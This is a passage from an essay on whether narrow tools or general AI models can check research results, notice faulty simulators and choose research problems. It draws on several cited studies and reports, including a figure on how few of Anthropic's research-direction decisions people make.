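Tools can do some of the work of judging results. A proof checker needs no general intelligence to confirm a proof. A simple program could have caught the inflated scores in Epoch AI's test by rerunning each finished method from several new random starting points and averaging the scores. Checks like these work when someone knows in advance what could go wrong.

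It is harder to notice that the evaluator itself is wrong. Jack Clark's newsletter describes a test in which an AI agent had to work out how heat passes through an unknown material, using a simulator and a few experiments of its own design. In some versions, the simulator left out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides of the sample. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled those versions reliably at their default settings. This suggests being both broad and strong helps a model here. It doesn't prove that breadth is necessary, because the reported results compare general models only with one another. A specialised program for detecting faulty simulators might do as well, at least for the kinds of fault its makers anticipated.

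Choosing problems is the research step that additional narrow tools seem least likely to handle. A narrow program can choose within a space that somebody has defined. Mario Krenn, who led the search for gravitational-wave detectors, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that he imagines a space of all physics experiments, with a fantastic new microscope or detector somewhere in it. His programs search parts of that space, but he decides which part is worth searching and what would count as fantastic. Jones (2026) similarly writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people must still decide "what hypothesis to test".

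Tools can also distort the choice of research problems by narrowing it, as Hao, Xu and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). If a tool works best on subjects with plenty of data, scientists who use it have a reason to move to those subjects. A network of narrow tools that chose problems by its own past success could have the same bias, and would then neglect the fields where it most needed new tools.

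Choosing designs well would matter less if testing them were fast and inexpensive. A program that can try a million designs in an hour can succeed even if it picks them badly, which is why evolutionary search works so well with a fast simulator. The choice matters most when each test is slow or expensive, and those are the tests where the scientists in the survey said work is piling up.

General models have begun to take over some of this choosing. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring a new direction, the scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

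According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. If people still had to do 5 per cent of the work at their current speed, automating the rest could make research at most twenty times faster. But the percentage of decisions people make doesn't show how much of the time those decisions take, and the few they keep may be the slowest and most important. Claude, which makes most of the other decisions, is also a general model, so this example doesn't show that narrow AI could do the same.
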